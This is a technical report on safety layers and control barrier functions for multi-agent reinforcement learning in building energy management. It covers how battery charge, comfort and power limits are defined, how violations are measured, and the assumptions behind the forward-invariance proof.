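# Safety layers for multi-agent reinforcement learning in building energy management: what they guarantee and what they do not

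## How learned controllers run a group of buildings, and where a safety layer sits

Building energy management is the control of the equipment that heats, cools and powers buildings, usually to lower bills, smooth the load on the electricity grid and keep rooms comfortable. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software controllers, usually one per building, learn to do this together by trial and error. Each learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps measurements to a proposed action, such as discharging the battery at one kilowatt. Training pushes a policy towards actions that score well, but those actions can still drain a battery too far or leave a bedroom at 17 °C. A safety layer sits between the policy and the equipment, where it checks each proposed action and corrects any that would break a limit.

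### The equipment and one control step

The houses in this literature mostly have the same few devices. Solar panels and the grid supply electricity, a battery stores it, a heat pump warms or cools the rooms, and a tank stores hot water. One simulated Texas house in *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking* (Nweye and Nagy, 2024) has a 4.0 kWh battery, a 2.3 kW heat pump, a tank that stores 1.7 kWh of heat and 1.2 kW of solar panels. At each step the controller sets one number for each device it controls. The battery and tank each take a number from −1 to 1, which is the share of capacity to discharge (negative) or charge (positive). The heat pump takes a number from 0 to 1, which is the share of its rated power to use. The controller affects the power drawn from the grid only indirectly. That power equals everything the house uses, including battery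 charging and loads the controller can't adjust, such as kettles and televisions, minus what the solar panels and battery supply.

A battery is easy to predict. Its state of charge is the stored energy as a fraction of usable capacity, and Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy (2026), in *Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts*, update it every hour with

$$SOC_{k+1} = SOC_k + \frac{p_k}{E},$$

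where $p_k$ is the energy that flows in during hour $k$ (negative for discharge) and $E$ is the capacity. A room is harder. The simplest model in Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, treats it as a single store of heat:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out}-T}{R} + Q_{hvac} + Q_{int} + Q_{sol}.$$

Here $C$ is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, $R$ is the resistance of the walls to heat flow, and the last three terms are heat from the HVAC equipment, from people and appliances, and from the sun. The controller sets only $Q_{hvac}$, and $C$ and $R$ have to be estimated from data. A safety layer can therefore usually calculate the battery's charge after a proposed action, but its forecast of the room's temperature depends on the weather, the occupants and a fitted model.

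For example, the battery in the Texas house might start an hourly step at a charge of 0.30, with a rule that it must not go below 0.20. The controller reads the charge, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the time and the electricity price. Its policy uses these readings to compute a battery action of −0.25, which means discharging a quarter of the battery's capacity, or 1 kWh. The safety layer calculates that this would leave the charge at 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, below the limit, and replaces the action with −0.10, the nearest one that leaves the battery at 0.20. The battery then delivers 0.4 kWh and the grid supplies the other 0.6 kWh. At the end of the hour, the controller receives new measurements and a reward, a single number that scores the step. The reward reflects the corrected action rather than the proposed one, which complicates training.

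A real building has more stages between the policy and the equipment. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a stack in which simple feedback loops hold each valve or fan at its setpoint while a slower supervisory controller chooses the setpoints, and a learned policy can attach at either level. In a trial by Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Building Energy System Control*, each policy chose a heat output for a ceiling panel. The software converted that into a valve position, clipped it to between 0 and 100% and sent it to the building's automation system every 15 minutes. Clipping, about the most basic correction possible, keeps the command within the valve's range but does not limit the room's temperature.

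### Reinforcement learning, with one policy per building

The standard mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is given the current state and action, and a reward $r$ for each step. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

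where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner needs no equations for the building, only a great many steps of experience. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost*, trained heat-pump controllers on 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes each, which is about 34 years of operation. Nobody can wait that long, and exploratory actions in an occupied building would annoy the occupants and might damage the equipment. Training therefore happens almost entirely in simulation.

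One policy could in principle run every building. The number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of buildings, though, and a single controller is also a single point of failure. The multi-agent version gives each building its own policy. In the six-house benchmark of Khouja, Jendoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing MARL for Energy Control*, each agent (a policy together with the devices it runs) sets the hot-water tank, the battery and the cooling. The reward at each step is

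$$r = -(0.1\,d + 0.1\,e + 0.1\,\rho + 0.1\,s),$$

with $d$ the deviation from the desired indoor temperature, $e$ the electricity used, $\rho$ the change in use since the previous step and $s$ a penalty for importing power instead of using local solar. The state of charge does not appear in it.

When several agents learn at the same time, each agent's environment changes as the others change their behaviour, a problem called non-stationarity. Suppose one house's agent learns to charge at 2 a.m. because the grid is quiet then. If the other agents learn the same thing, 2 a.m. becomes the new peak, and the first agent faces a different problem although nothing in its house has changed. The common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. Many of these algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation, and use its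 estimates to adjust the policy. During training, the critic receives the states of all the buildings. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each policy acts on its own building's measurements plus any signal sent to all of them. Of the 34 multi-agent building studies that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 22 used a central critic.

The benefit of training with a central critic is less settled than its popularity suggests. Khouja and colleagues trained the same algorithm with a central critic and with independent critics, and the independent version scored better on average and in its worst cases. The centrally trained policies also varied more across random seeds, which the researchers attributed to the size of the critic's input. They trained and tested on the same three months of data, so they did not test either version on unfamiliar weather.

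For a safety layer, how policies are executed matters more than how they are trained. A policy that acts on local measurements has no access to the neighbouring policies' proposed actions in the same step, so twenty-five houses can each take an action that is harmless on its own and together overload the transformer that serves them.

### Penalties, expected totals and limits at every step

The easiest way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward when they occur. With a reward of the form $-\text{energy} - w \times \text{violation}$, a controller scores higher by committing a violation whenever the energy saved exceeds $w$ times the violation. Liebeskind and colleagues tested twelve values of the weight $w$ on one simulated Brussels house with a heat pump and no cooling. They measured discomfort in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort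 band (the range of indoor temperature that the controller is meant to keep) for one hour. At the lowest weights, the best policy was not to heat at all, which produced 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort over a two-week winter test, an average of about seven degrees outside the band. At $w = 2$, a controller trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) reduced discomfort to 13.1 kelvin-hours. Raising the weight fiftyfold, to 100, reduced it to 3.8 but used 47% more energy, and none of the weights tested brought it to zero.

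With several buildings, averaging can also weaken the penalty for discomfort in any one of them, and the reward then hardly depends on how the discomfort is distributed. Mohammadi and colleagues average the comfort penalty over 25 houses, so one house five degrees outside its comfort band adds no more to the penalty than all 25 being a fifth of a degree outside.

A constrained Markov decision process takes violations out of the reward and gives them a budget. Each step has a cost $c_t$, for instance the degrees outside the comfort band, and the policy must satisfy

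$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

The bound applies to an expected total. A policy that breaks the limit by one unit every day can have about the same expected total as one that keeps it for nine days and breaks it by ten units on the tenth, but the two will affect a battery or a fuse differently. Discounting weakens the bound further. With the factor of 0.99 per 15-minute step that Liebeskind and colleagues used, a violation a day ahead counts for 38% of an immediate one, and a violation a week ahead for about a thousandth. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this kind of bound with a state-wise constrained process, which requires $c_t \le \omega$ at every step of every run, where $\omega$ is the permitted cost of a single step. A limit on state of charge is naturally state-wise.

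In theory, if costs are never negative, a budget of $d = 0$ on the expected total cost also requires zero cost at every step, except in runs of probability zero. Liebeskind and colleagues trained with that budget. Their method raises a penalty weight while the estimated violation exceeds the budget. In all ten runs the weight climbed to its ceiling of 100 and stayed there, so in practice the constraint became a penalty with a large weight. The trained policies still left 7.5 or 12.7 kelvin-hours of discomfort, depending on the algorithm. No policy could have met the budget, because an episode could begin outside the comfort band and the house could not cool itself.

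A safety layer checks each action just before it is executed, without changing how the policy ranks actions. Designers can also use it during training. The check is usually a condition on a barrier function, a function of the state that is zero or positive exactly where every limit holds. The layer can select only actions the equipment offers, so in the Brussels house on a hot afternoon it would have had no safe action to select.

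### Rule-based control and model predictive control

Published studies of learned policies nearly always compare them with one or both of two older methods. Rule-based control follows a fixed schedule and a thermostat. In the 25-house study, the rule-based controller charges the batteries between 22:00 and 08:00, discharges them between 14:00 and 21:00, and switches the heating on and off to keep the temperature within the band.

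Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit model and explicit limits. Every 15 minutes, the version in Liebeskind and colleagues' study uses a thermal model and a weather forecast to plan the heat pump's next 24 hours in 96 steps, then applies only the first step. Engineers usually let the plan exceed a comfort limit with a large penalty, because otherwise the optimiser might find no solution on a cold morning and send the building no command. The real building stays within the limits only to the extent that the model and the forecast are accurate. Even with perfect forecasts, the strictest MPC in that study left 4.3 kelvin-hours of discomfort. It took about four seconds per decision, compared with 22 microseconds for the learned policy, but both are well within the 15-minute interval. A safety layer also uses a model and explicit limits, but in its simplest form it looks only one step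 ahead and leaves economic optimisation to the policy.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared these methods on 25 simulated houses in Vermont in February. The group had to keep its total load constant while each house stayed between 20 and 24 °C. In the table, MAPPO is a multi-agent algorithm with a central critic, and the hybrid uses MPC to control the batteries and learned policies to control the heating.

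| Controller | Average error in group load | Hours outside the band | Discomfort per house (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 42.3% | 14.1% | 26.8 |
| Central MPC | 8.8% | 24.8% | 105.9 |
| Independent learners (SAC) | 24.8% | 17.5% | 46.9 |
| MAPPO | 37.8% | 19.2% | 125.6 |
| Hybrid | 4.8% | 16.8% | 102.5 |

The thermostat rules kept people most comfortable but failed to hold the load. Central MPC held the load much better by relying on the houses that could shift the most heating, but some of those houses got cold. Its error was only 1.6% in January, the month that supplied the data for its thermal models, but those models worked less well in February. None of the five controllers had a safety layer for comfort. The MPC's comfort limits were soft, and the learned controllers had only the averaged penalty.

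### Simulators, and how much has reached real buildings

Three simulators recur in this work. EnergyPlus is a physics-based engine that calculates heat flows from a detailed description of a building. BOPTEST offers ready-made, high-fidelity models of individual buildings, with fixed test periods so that different controllers face the same weather and occupants. The Brussels house is one of its cases. CityLearn simulates whole neighbourhoods and is the usual choice for multi-agent studies, including the six-house and 25-house studies above. *CityLearn v2* (2024) draws its virtual communities from a dataset of energy use across the US building stock.

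CityLearn gains speed by simplifying how it models buildings. According to Nweye and Nagy, a neural network trained on EnergyPlus output predicts each house's indoor temperature, and training one takes about five minutes on an ordinary computer. CityLearn therefore measures comfort using a network's approximation of a physics model of the house. The first release had no temperature model and assumed that heating always met demand, so experiments on it could test battery limits but could not detect a cold room.

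Very little of this work has been tested in real buildings. *A Systematic Review of Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Building-to-District Energy Networks* (Steib, Ohlson Timoudas and Wang, 2026) examined 22 studies and found that all but one relied solely on simulation. It also found limited attention to safety and constraint satisfaction, especially where control was most distributed. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 33 of 34 multi-agent studies used only simulation. Single-agent learning has had more time in real buildings, but still not much. For homes, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a combined total of 43 days for all earlier peer-reviewed field experiments known to its authors. Wang and colleagues' own trial covered 18 zones of one commercial building in Syracuse, New York, over 42 winter days, with the learned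 policies and the standard controller running on alternate days. The reward included a penalty for discomfort, but there was no automatic safety layer, and when communication failed, someone manually switched the building back to its standard controller.

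## Deciding what counts as a violation: battery charge, comfort and power limits

Designers must define a safety layer's limits before building it, and limits written in the same form can have very different consequences when a controller breaks them. Letting a battery fall to 8% charge when its floor is 10% does almost no harm, while charging a cell well past its maximum voltage can start a fire. A layer that enforces every limit equally strictly will sometimes let a house get cold to save a few euros on a tariff.

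### A battery has two sets of limits

The charge window, for example 10 to 90%, is a choice to give up some capacity for a longer battery life, because lithium-ion cells age faster when they sit nearly full or cycle deeply. With that window, the 4 kWh battery in the Texas house would keep 3.2 kWh of usable storage. One evening at 8% adds very little wear, but a breach every evening might noticeably shorten the battery's life or raise a question about the warranty.

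The limits that prevent damage and fire are limits on each cell's voltage, current and temperature. In *Study on the Multi-Stage Evolution of Thermal Runaway and the Flammability Threshold*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested lithium iron phosphate cells, a common type in home batteries, charging them to 3.65 volts and discharging them to 2.5 volts. Charging a cell past its maximum voltage can cause thermal runaway, in which reactions inside the cell release heat faster than it can escape. According to *Battery Cloud with Advanced Algorithms* (2022), excessive charging current can also cause thermal runaway, and running a cell too hot or too cold can damage it irreversibly. Discharging a cell far below its minimum voltage can dissolve copper inside it, which may short-circuit the cell during a later charge. A healthy cell at 8% or 93% charge is still within all these limits.

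The battery management system (BMS), a set of electronics in the battery pack, enforces the cell limits by measuring voltages, temperatures and current many times a minute. As a cell approaches a limit, the BMS usually reduces the current it permits. If the cell crosses the limit, the BMS disconnects the pack, regardless of the policy's action, and the building has no battery until the system resets. If the battery was supplying 3 kW of an 8 kW evening load, the power drawn from the grid jumps from 5 to 8 kW, which may break a power limit that the safety layer was meant to enforce. The weakest cell can trigger the disconnection on its own, so a pack can disconnect while its reported charge is still 15%.

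That reported charge is an estimate because no sensor measures state of charge directly. The BMS adds up the current flowing in and out and corrects the total using the voltage. A current sensor that is wrong by 0.1 amps shifts the estimate for a 100 amp-hour battery by 2.4 percentage points a day. In lithium iron phosphate cells, the voltage hardly changes over most of the range, so the BMS can't correct the estimate well until the battery is nearly full or empty. A strict 90% ceiling on charge can therefore make the estimate worse, and the designer may need to allow an occasional full charge. Energy-Storage.news' *Growing need for BESS quality control, risk management strategies* names estimation errors as an operational and financial risk for large storage projects.

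Conversion losses add a smaller error. *A Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Battery Storage Scheduling* (Ghione, Randazzo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a battery delivers 93.5% of the energy taken out of it. At that efficiency, the corrected action in the Texas example, which delivers 0.4 kWh, would leave the battery at 19.3% charge instead of 20%.

The same study shows how loosely "violation" can be defined in simulations. Its battery, at an Italian transport hub, has a minimum charge of zero and a maximum of full capacity, so violating the minimum means trying to draw energy that the battery doesn't hold. The battery must also charge only from surplus solar power. For the policies with a safety layer, and for an MPC working from forecasts, more than 80% of violations were of this solar rule. Breaking it would mean charging partly from the grid, which doesn't harm the battery.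 During testing, the simulation replaced every violating action with zero, to represent the protection devices that a real site would have, so the published violation rates count actions that the simulation blocked.

### Does leaving the charge window risk a fire?

Overcharging experiments give little support to the argument, sometimes made by designers, that a charge window is needed to prevent thermal runaway. *Systems and Methods for Transformation and Degradation Analysis* summarises a test in which Ouyang and colleagues kept charging a commercial cell past full. Its temperature stayed fairly steady up to 120% charge. The cell swelled at 145%, ruptured at 167% and went into thermal runaway at 169%. Repeated slight overcharging is more worrying than this test suggests. In *Failure Mechanism and Thermal Runaway in Batteries during Micro-Overcharge Aging*, cells that had failed after such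 treatment began to heat themselves at only 55.8 °C. Both experiments charged cells past full, which the BMS is meant to prevent, so they don't apply to a battery that reaches 93% when its window ends at 90%.

A high charge does make a fire worse once something else has started it. Qi and colleagues heated five cells, one at each of five charge levels, until they failed. All five began rapid self-heating between 180 and 188 °C, with no clear trend across charge levels. The empty cell peaked at 194 °C and the full one at 357 °C. The full cell also released 2.33 moles of gas, compared with less than one mole from cells at half charge or below, and its gas could ignite at a much lower concentration in air. With only one cell per level, small differences would be unreliable, but the differences in peak temperature and gas are large.

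Other causes of failure show a similar pattern. In *Insight Into Puncture-Induced Thermal Runaway in Lithium-Ion Batteries to Reduce Fire Risks*, Zhao, Bo and colleagues (2025) report that a charge above 60% doubles the probability that a punctured cell goes into runaway. In *Thermal Safety Frontiers in Electrochemical Energy Storage*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2026) review evidence that runaway begins at lower temperatures in fuller cells and earlier in cells that are charging. Qi and colleagues did not find the temperature effect in their cells. None of this evidence shows a threshold at 90%.

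The best evidence for the argument comes from South Korea, where a series of large storage systems burned in 2018 and 2019. EPRI (2024), a US energy research institute, analysed 26 storage failures worldwide for which it could identify a cause, using a database that excludes home batteries. It attributed many of the Korean fires to operation because the charge just before the fire was above the recommended limit, and a significant fraction began above 90% charge. EPRI adds that faulty cells might also explain these fires. Batteries that store solar power often sit nearly full for hours, so some fires would start at a high charge by chance. EPRI attributed only three of the 26 failures directly to cells, but it classed others as control failures because a narrower operating window could have protected weak cells.

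A recall of home batteries shows that fires can also start in ordinary use. *Tesla Recalls Powerwall 2 AC Battery Power Systems* (2025), a notice from the US consumer safety regulator (CPSC), covers about 10,500 units with cells that could fail and overheat. Tesla had received 22 reports of overheating, five of them involving fire. It remotely discharged the affected units until it could replace them. WorkSafe Queensland's *Urgent product recall*, for the same model in Australia, attributes the fault to cells from an outside supplier. Keeping the batteries within a charge window could not have repaired those cells, but discharging them left much less energy to feed a fire.

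Charging or discharging a sound battery beyond a 10 to 90% window is thus very unlikely to start a fire if the BMS is working. Someone who suspects weak cells has good reason to lower the upper limit, perhaps to 60 or 70%, and should record that this limit is for safety.

### Comfort bands and occupied hours

Comfort standards describe what most people find acceptable. *Standard 55-2020*, from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, is meant to satisfy 80% of occupants. Its acceptable temperature range varies with thermal radiation, humidity, air speed, clothing and physical activity. The standard applies to healthy adults, and designers may not use it to override health or safety requirements.

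The European standard EN 16798-1 does offer bands, which are easier to turn into limits. Boerstra (2019) gives these examples, in degrees Celsius:

| Category | Bedroom, winter | Office, winter | Bedroom or office, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21–25 | 21–23 | 23.5–25.5 |
| II | 20–25 | 20–24 | 23–26 |
| III | 18–25 | 19–25 | 22–27 |

*Report on Case Study to EN 16798-1* (Socal, 2021) describes these categories as high, normal and poor comfort. The standard is voluntary unless a country writes it into its building code. Its figures are operative temperatures, which combine the temperatures of the air and the surrounding surfaces. In a bedroom with 21 °C air and surfaces averaging 17 °C, the operative temperature is about 19 °C. If the thermostat measures only air temperature, the bedroom would be classed as Category I instead of Category III.

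The choice of comfort band can change a result as much as the choice of controller. Mohammadi and colleagues' 25-house study used 20 to 24 °C, which matches the Category II winter band for offices. A bedroom at 24.5 °C counts as a violation in that study, although it falls within the Category II band for bedrooms. In the European Commission manual *Level(s) indicator 4.2*, Dodd, Donatello and Cordella (2020) measure the percentage of time outside a much wider range, 18 to 27 °C.

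Whether a temperature counts as a violation also depends on whether anyone is in the building. Socal notes that EN 16798-1 has reduced set-points for hours when nobody needs comfort. BREEAM's *Acceptable deviations* (2025), guidance for a building certification scheme, allows thermal modelling results to deviate from the Category II criteria for up to 6% of occupied hours in a year. For an office with 2,500 occupied hours, that is 150 hours, but only 1.7% of all 8,760 hours in the year.

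A comfort band that changes with occupancy can also tighten faster than the building can warm. Suppose an office may fall to 16 °C overnight but must be at 20 °C by 08:00. If it warms by one degree an hour, heating has to start by 04:00, but a layer that looks only one 15-minute step ahead would not detect the problem until 07:45. The designer can avoid this by raising the lower limit gradually from 04:00. The limit should rise at the rate the heating can achieve on a cold morning, when the building warms most slowly.

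### When cold or heat becomes a health matter

The WHO's *Housing and Health Guidelines* (2018) strongly recommend keeping homes warm enough to protect health and give 18 °C as a widely accepted minimum in temperate and colder climates. Older people, children and people with chronic illnesses may need warmer homes. The evidence does not establish an exact threshold, but it links colder homes to worse health. Scottish studies found that high blood pressure was more common among people whose homes were below 18 °C, and below 16 °C the odds were nearly five times as high. Among adults with chronic lung disease, those who spent more hours at 21 °C or above had better health.

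A lower limit of 20 °C in a healthy adult's home is therefore mostly about comfort, while a limit of 18 °C is about health. For someone with a lung disease, 20 °C may be a health limit as well. The controller can't infer this from temperature readings, so the installer has to ask about the occupants' health.

No comparable number exists for heat. The WHO (2018) guidelines make only a conditional recommendation to protect people from excess indoor heat. Their reviewers found six studies, none of which could show whether indoor temperatures above 24 °C increase the illnesses and deaths that the review had prioritised. One Dutch study of 113 elderly people did find that, between 20.8 and 29.3 °C, each extra degree raised the risk of disturbed sleep by 24%. The guidelines advise particular care for infants and for elderly, sick or disabled people. A designer still has to choose an upper limit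 for a home with such occupants, but should present it as a judgement suited to them and to the local climate.

### Contracts, breakers and transformers

Power limits are all expressed in kilowatts or amps, but they work differently. Under many commercial tariffs, exceeding a contractual peak only raises the bill, because the customer is charged for the highest 15- or 30-minute average in the month. At €10 per kilowatt, a building that reaches 53 kW instead of 50 pays €30 more. After that, keeping below 50 kW for the rest of the month saves nothing, so a safety layer that still enforces 50 kW may make rooms cold for no benefit. Some household contracts are stricter, as in Italy, where the meter can cut the supply if a home exceeds its contracted power for long enough.

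A circuit breaker protects wiring from overheating by disconnecting the circuit when the current is too high for too long. Under the international standard for household breakers, IEC 60898, a common breaker must carry 13% more than its rated current for an hour without tripping, and must trip within an hour at 45% more. Much larger currents trip it almost at once. An overload may not show up in hourly averages. A house that draws 20 kW for 15 minutes and 8 kW for the next 45 averages 11 kW. This is well below the 14.5 kW a 63-amp breaker is rated to carry on a single-phase 230-volt supply, but the 20 kW draw is 38% above the rating and could trip the breaker.

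A transformer's limit is mainly thermal. Its windings heat up over minutes and its oil over hours, so it can carry more than its rating for a while, especially on a cold night. Heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so a 20% overload produces 44% more heat. Overloading usually makes the insulation age faster. A common engineering rule is that ordinary paper insulation ages twice as fast with every 6 °C rise in temperature. A short overload may do little damage, but the same overload every evening in a heatwave can shorten the transformer's life by years. A severe overload can blow a fuse and cut off every house the transformer serves.

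### Four ways to measure a violation

Let $e_k$ be the number of degrees outside the comfort band in step $k$, or zero inside it. For $N$ steps of $\Delta t$ hours each,

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{number of steps with } e_k>0}{N}, \qquad \text{kelvin-hours} = \sum_k e_k\,\Delta t, \qquad \text{worst deviation} = \max_k e_k.$$

For power, $e_k$ is the number of kilowatts above the limit, and the sum becomes the energy above the limit in kilowatt-hours.

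Suppose the comfort band starts at 20 °C, and compare two days that are otherwise within it:

| Time below the band | Violation rate | Kelvin-hours | Worst deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour at 15 °C | 4% | 5 | 5 °C |
| Ten hours at 19.5 °C | 42% | 5 | 0.5 °C |

With a lower comfort limit of 20 °C, the violation rate is ten times lower for a day with one hour at 15 °C than for a day with ten hours at 19.5 °C, although most people would much prefer the second day. Both days total 5 kelvin-hours below the limit. Squaring each hourly deviation before adding them up gives 25 for the first day and 2.5 for the second, which is closer to how people would experience them. The European technical report that accompanies EN 16798-1 (CEN, 2019) covers both hourly and degree-hour criteria, so a designer can report both without inventing a new measure.

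In real comparisons, too, the ranking of controllers can depend on the measure. In the 25-house study, MAPPO was outside the comfort band for fewer hours than central MPC but produced more kelvin-hours of violation, because its average excursion was about 50% larger. Averaging kelvin-hours over houses, like averaging a penalty, can also hide one very cold house.

The violation rate is especially sensitive to small sensor errors when a safety layer is used. A layer that makes the smallest possible correction tends to hold the room right at the limit, where an error of 0.05 °C can make hours of acceptable temperatures count as violations. Designers can avoid this by stating a tolerance, such as 0.1 °C, provided they choose it before looking at the results.

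What the rate is a share of matters too. Ghione and colleagues calculated violations as a share of all hours and as a share of hours when the battery was active:

| Controller | All hours | Active hours only |
|---|---|---|
| MPC with forecasts | 4.50% | 25.16% |
| Safety layer | 1.26% | 10.33% |
| Safety layer plus a reward for safe actions | 1.55% | 6.47% |

The policy with only a safety layer looks best over all hours, partly because it left the battery idle more often. These figures imply that the battery was active in about 12% of hours under that policy, compared with 24% under the policy that also had the reward. In *Electric vehicle battery charging with safe-RL*, Trimboli, Avila and Antonelli instead report the share of simulated charging episodes in which the battery got too hot, which was 31% without any protection and zero with a safety layer. An episode with one hot step counts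 the same as an episode with a hundred, though this doesn't affect the zero result.

Energy above a limit has the same weakness as kelvin-hours. Exceeding the 14.5 kW limit by 12 kW for five minutes gives 1 kWh, and so does exceeding it by 1 kW for an hour. The short overload could trip the 63-amp breaker, but the long one should not.

### Sorting the limits

Where to enforce a limit depends first on how fast a breach develops. A controller that acts every 15 minutes can't stop a short circuit or a cell overvoltage that develops in seconds, so hardware protection must. The safety layer is suited to preventing breaches that it can predict at least one step ahead and that would harm someone, damage equipment or trip the hardware protection. If a breach would only cost money or cause mild discomfort, the policy can trade it off against other objectives.

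| Limit | Where to enforce it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Cell voltage, current and temperature | BMS | Number of disconnections |
| Wiring current | Breaker, with a lower limit in the safety layer | Trips; size and length of the largest overload |
| Charge window | Safety layer | Lowest and highest charge |
| Transformer load | Safety layer, with fuses as backup | Estimated winding temperature, or energy above the rating and longest overload |
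| 18 °C in an occupied home | Safety layer, as far as the heating can hold it | Lowest temperature and kelvin-hours, for each house |
| Comfort band above 18 °C | Cost in the reward | Kelvin-hours in occupied hours |
| Contractual peak | Cost in the reward | Extra charge per month |

Some limits belong in the safety layer only in certain circumstances. A contractual peak belongs there if exceeding it cuts off the supply, and so does a higher minimum temperature if an occupant is ill. A charge window that exists only to slow ageing can be treated as a penalty instead, provided the layer still keeps the battery away from charge levels at which the battery management system would disconnect it.

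The safety layer's limits should also leave a margin before the hardware's own protection acts. If the BMS disconnects the battery at a true charge of 5% and the charge estimate can be off by four percentage points, a floor of 10% leaves one point to spare, but a floor of 8% could let the battery disconnect during the evening peak. The designer should rank the limits by priority, because on a very cold night the heating needed to hold 18 °C may exceed what the breaker can carry.

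## Turning a limit into a barrier condition and a correction

The designer has to turn each limit chosen for the safety layer into a condition that software can check before an action runs. Usually, a function h measures the system's distance from the limit, and the condition restricts how much of that distance one action may use up.

### The function h and the safe set

Write $x$ for the state of the building, such as its battery charge and temperatures, and $u$ for the action. For each limit, the designer picks a function $h(x)$ that is positive on the permitted side, zero exactly at the limit and negative beyond it. For a maximum charge of 0.90, $h = 0.90 - SOC$. For a minimum room temperature of 18 °C, $h = T - 18$. The safe set contains the states in which every limit holds:

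$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every limit } i\}.$$

A limit on the house's power draw needs no such function, because the draw in the coming step depends directly on the action. The layer can rule out actions that would push the draw over the limit.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between control invariance and forward invariance, two easily confused properties of a set. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some available actions would keep the system inside. It is forward invariant under a particular controller if that controller's actions keep the system inside. A safety layer can make a set forward invariant only if the set is already control invariant. For example, a home at 18 °C with a broken heater is in the safe set, but no safety layer can keep it there on a cold night.

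### The condition in continuous time

Most of the theory treats time as continuous and restricts the rate at which h may change:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. At the limit h is zero, so h may not fall any further. Away from the limit h may fall, and the further away the system is, the faster it may approach. A function h is a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has an available action that meets this condition. The simpler rule that h must never fall would also be safe, but Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is too restrictive. Under that rule, a battery with a maximum charge could never charge at all.

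*From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) applies the condition to a model of three connected rooms. It is −1 °C outside, each room has a 50 °C heater with an adjustable valve, and no room may fall below 25 °C. When all three rooms are at 25 °C, each loses 1.56 degrees per unit of time to the outside, and a fully open valve would add 2 degrees. The condition therefore requires each valve to be at least 78% open. With $\alpha(h)=h$, rooms at 26 °C may cool by up to one degree per unit of time, so 32% is enough. Above about 26.7 °C the condition requires no heating.

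Whether h is a control barrier function can depend on the weather. With the same coefficients and all three rooms at 25 °C, fully open valves can hold that temperature only while the outdoor temperature is above about −8.3 °C. On a colder night, $h = T - 25$ is no longer a control barrier function.

### The condition in discrete time

Building controllers act in steps, so their version of the condition compares h at one step with h at the next:

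$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

The layer uses its nominal model, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k)$, to predict the next state from the current state and the proposed action. The parameter $\gamma$ is the largest share of the remaining distance to the limit that one step may use. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a battery may move at most halfway to its limit in one step. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) uses $\alpha$ where this report uses $1-\gamma$, so its strictest setting is 1 and its loosest is 0.

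A value of $\gamma$ means little without the length of the step. If the continuous condition holds with $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$, then h can shrink no faster than exponentially, and over a step of length $\Delta t$

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge e^{-\kappa\Delta t}\,h(x_k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma = 1-e^{-\kappa\Delta t}.$$

Wang, Cohen and colleagues derive the same link for other choices of $\alpha$. If a designer moves from hourly to 15-minute steps but keeps $\gamma = 0.5$, the system can use up 94% of the distance to the limit in an hour, compared with 50% before. To keep the original hourly allowance, the designer has to lower $\gamma$ to about 0.16.

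### The proof and its assumptions

Forward invariance follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in the safe set, so $h(x_0) \ge 0$. If $h(x_k) \ge 0$ at some step and the layer applies an action that meets the condition, then

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k) \ge 0,$$

because $1-\gamma$ is not negative. The next state is therefore in the safe set too, and so is every later one. Repeating the inequality gives $h(x_k) \ge (1-\gamma)^k h(x_0)$, which means the distance can shrink towards zero but never past it. With several limits, the argument applies to each in turn. The proof needs $\gamma \le 1$. If $\gamma$ were 1.2, a battery 0.05 below its maximum charge could end the step 0.01 above it.

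The algebra is short, but the result depends on six assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail in a building |
|---|---|
| The system starts in the safe set | Someone charged the battery to 93% before switching the layer on |
| The nominal model is correct | The battery has lost capacity with age, so each kilowatt-hour raises the charge by more than the model predicts |
| The layer knows the disturbances, or bounds on them | The night is colder than the forecast, or someone opens a window |
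| A safe action is always available | The heat pump is too small for the coldest nights |
| The equipment executes the corrected action exactly | The heat pump interrupts heating to defrost itself |
| Meeting the limit at the time steps is enough | The temperature peaks between two hourly checks |

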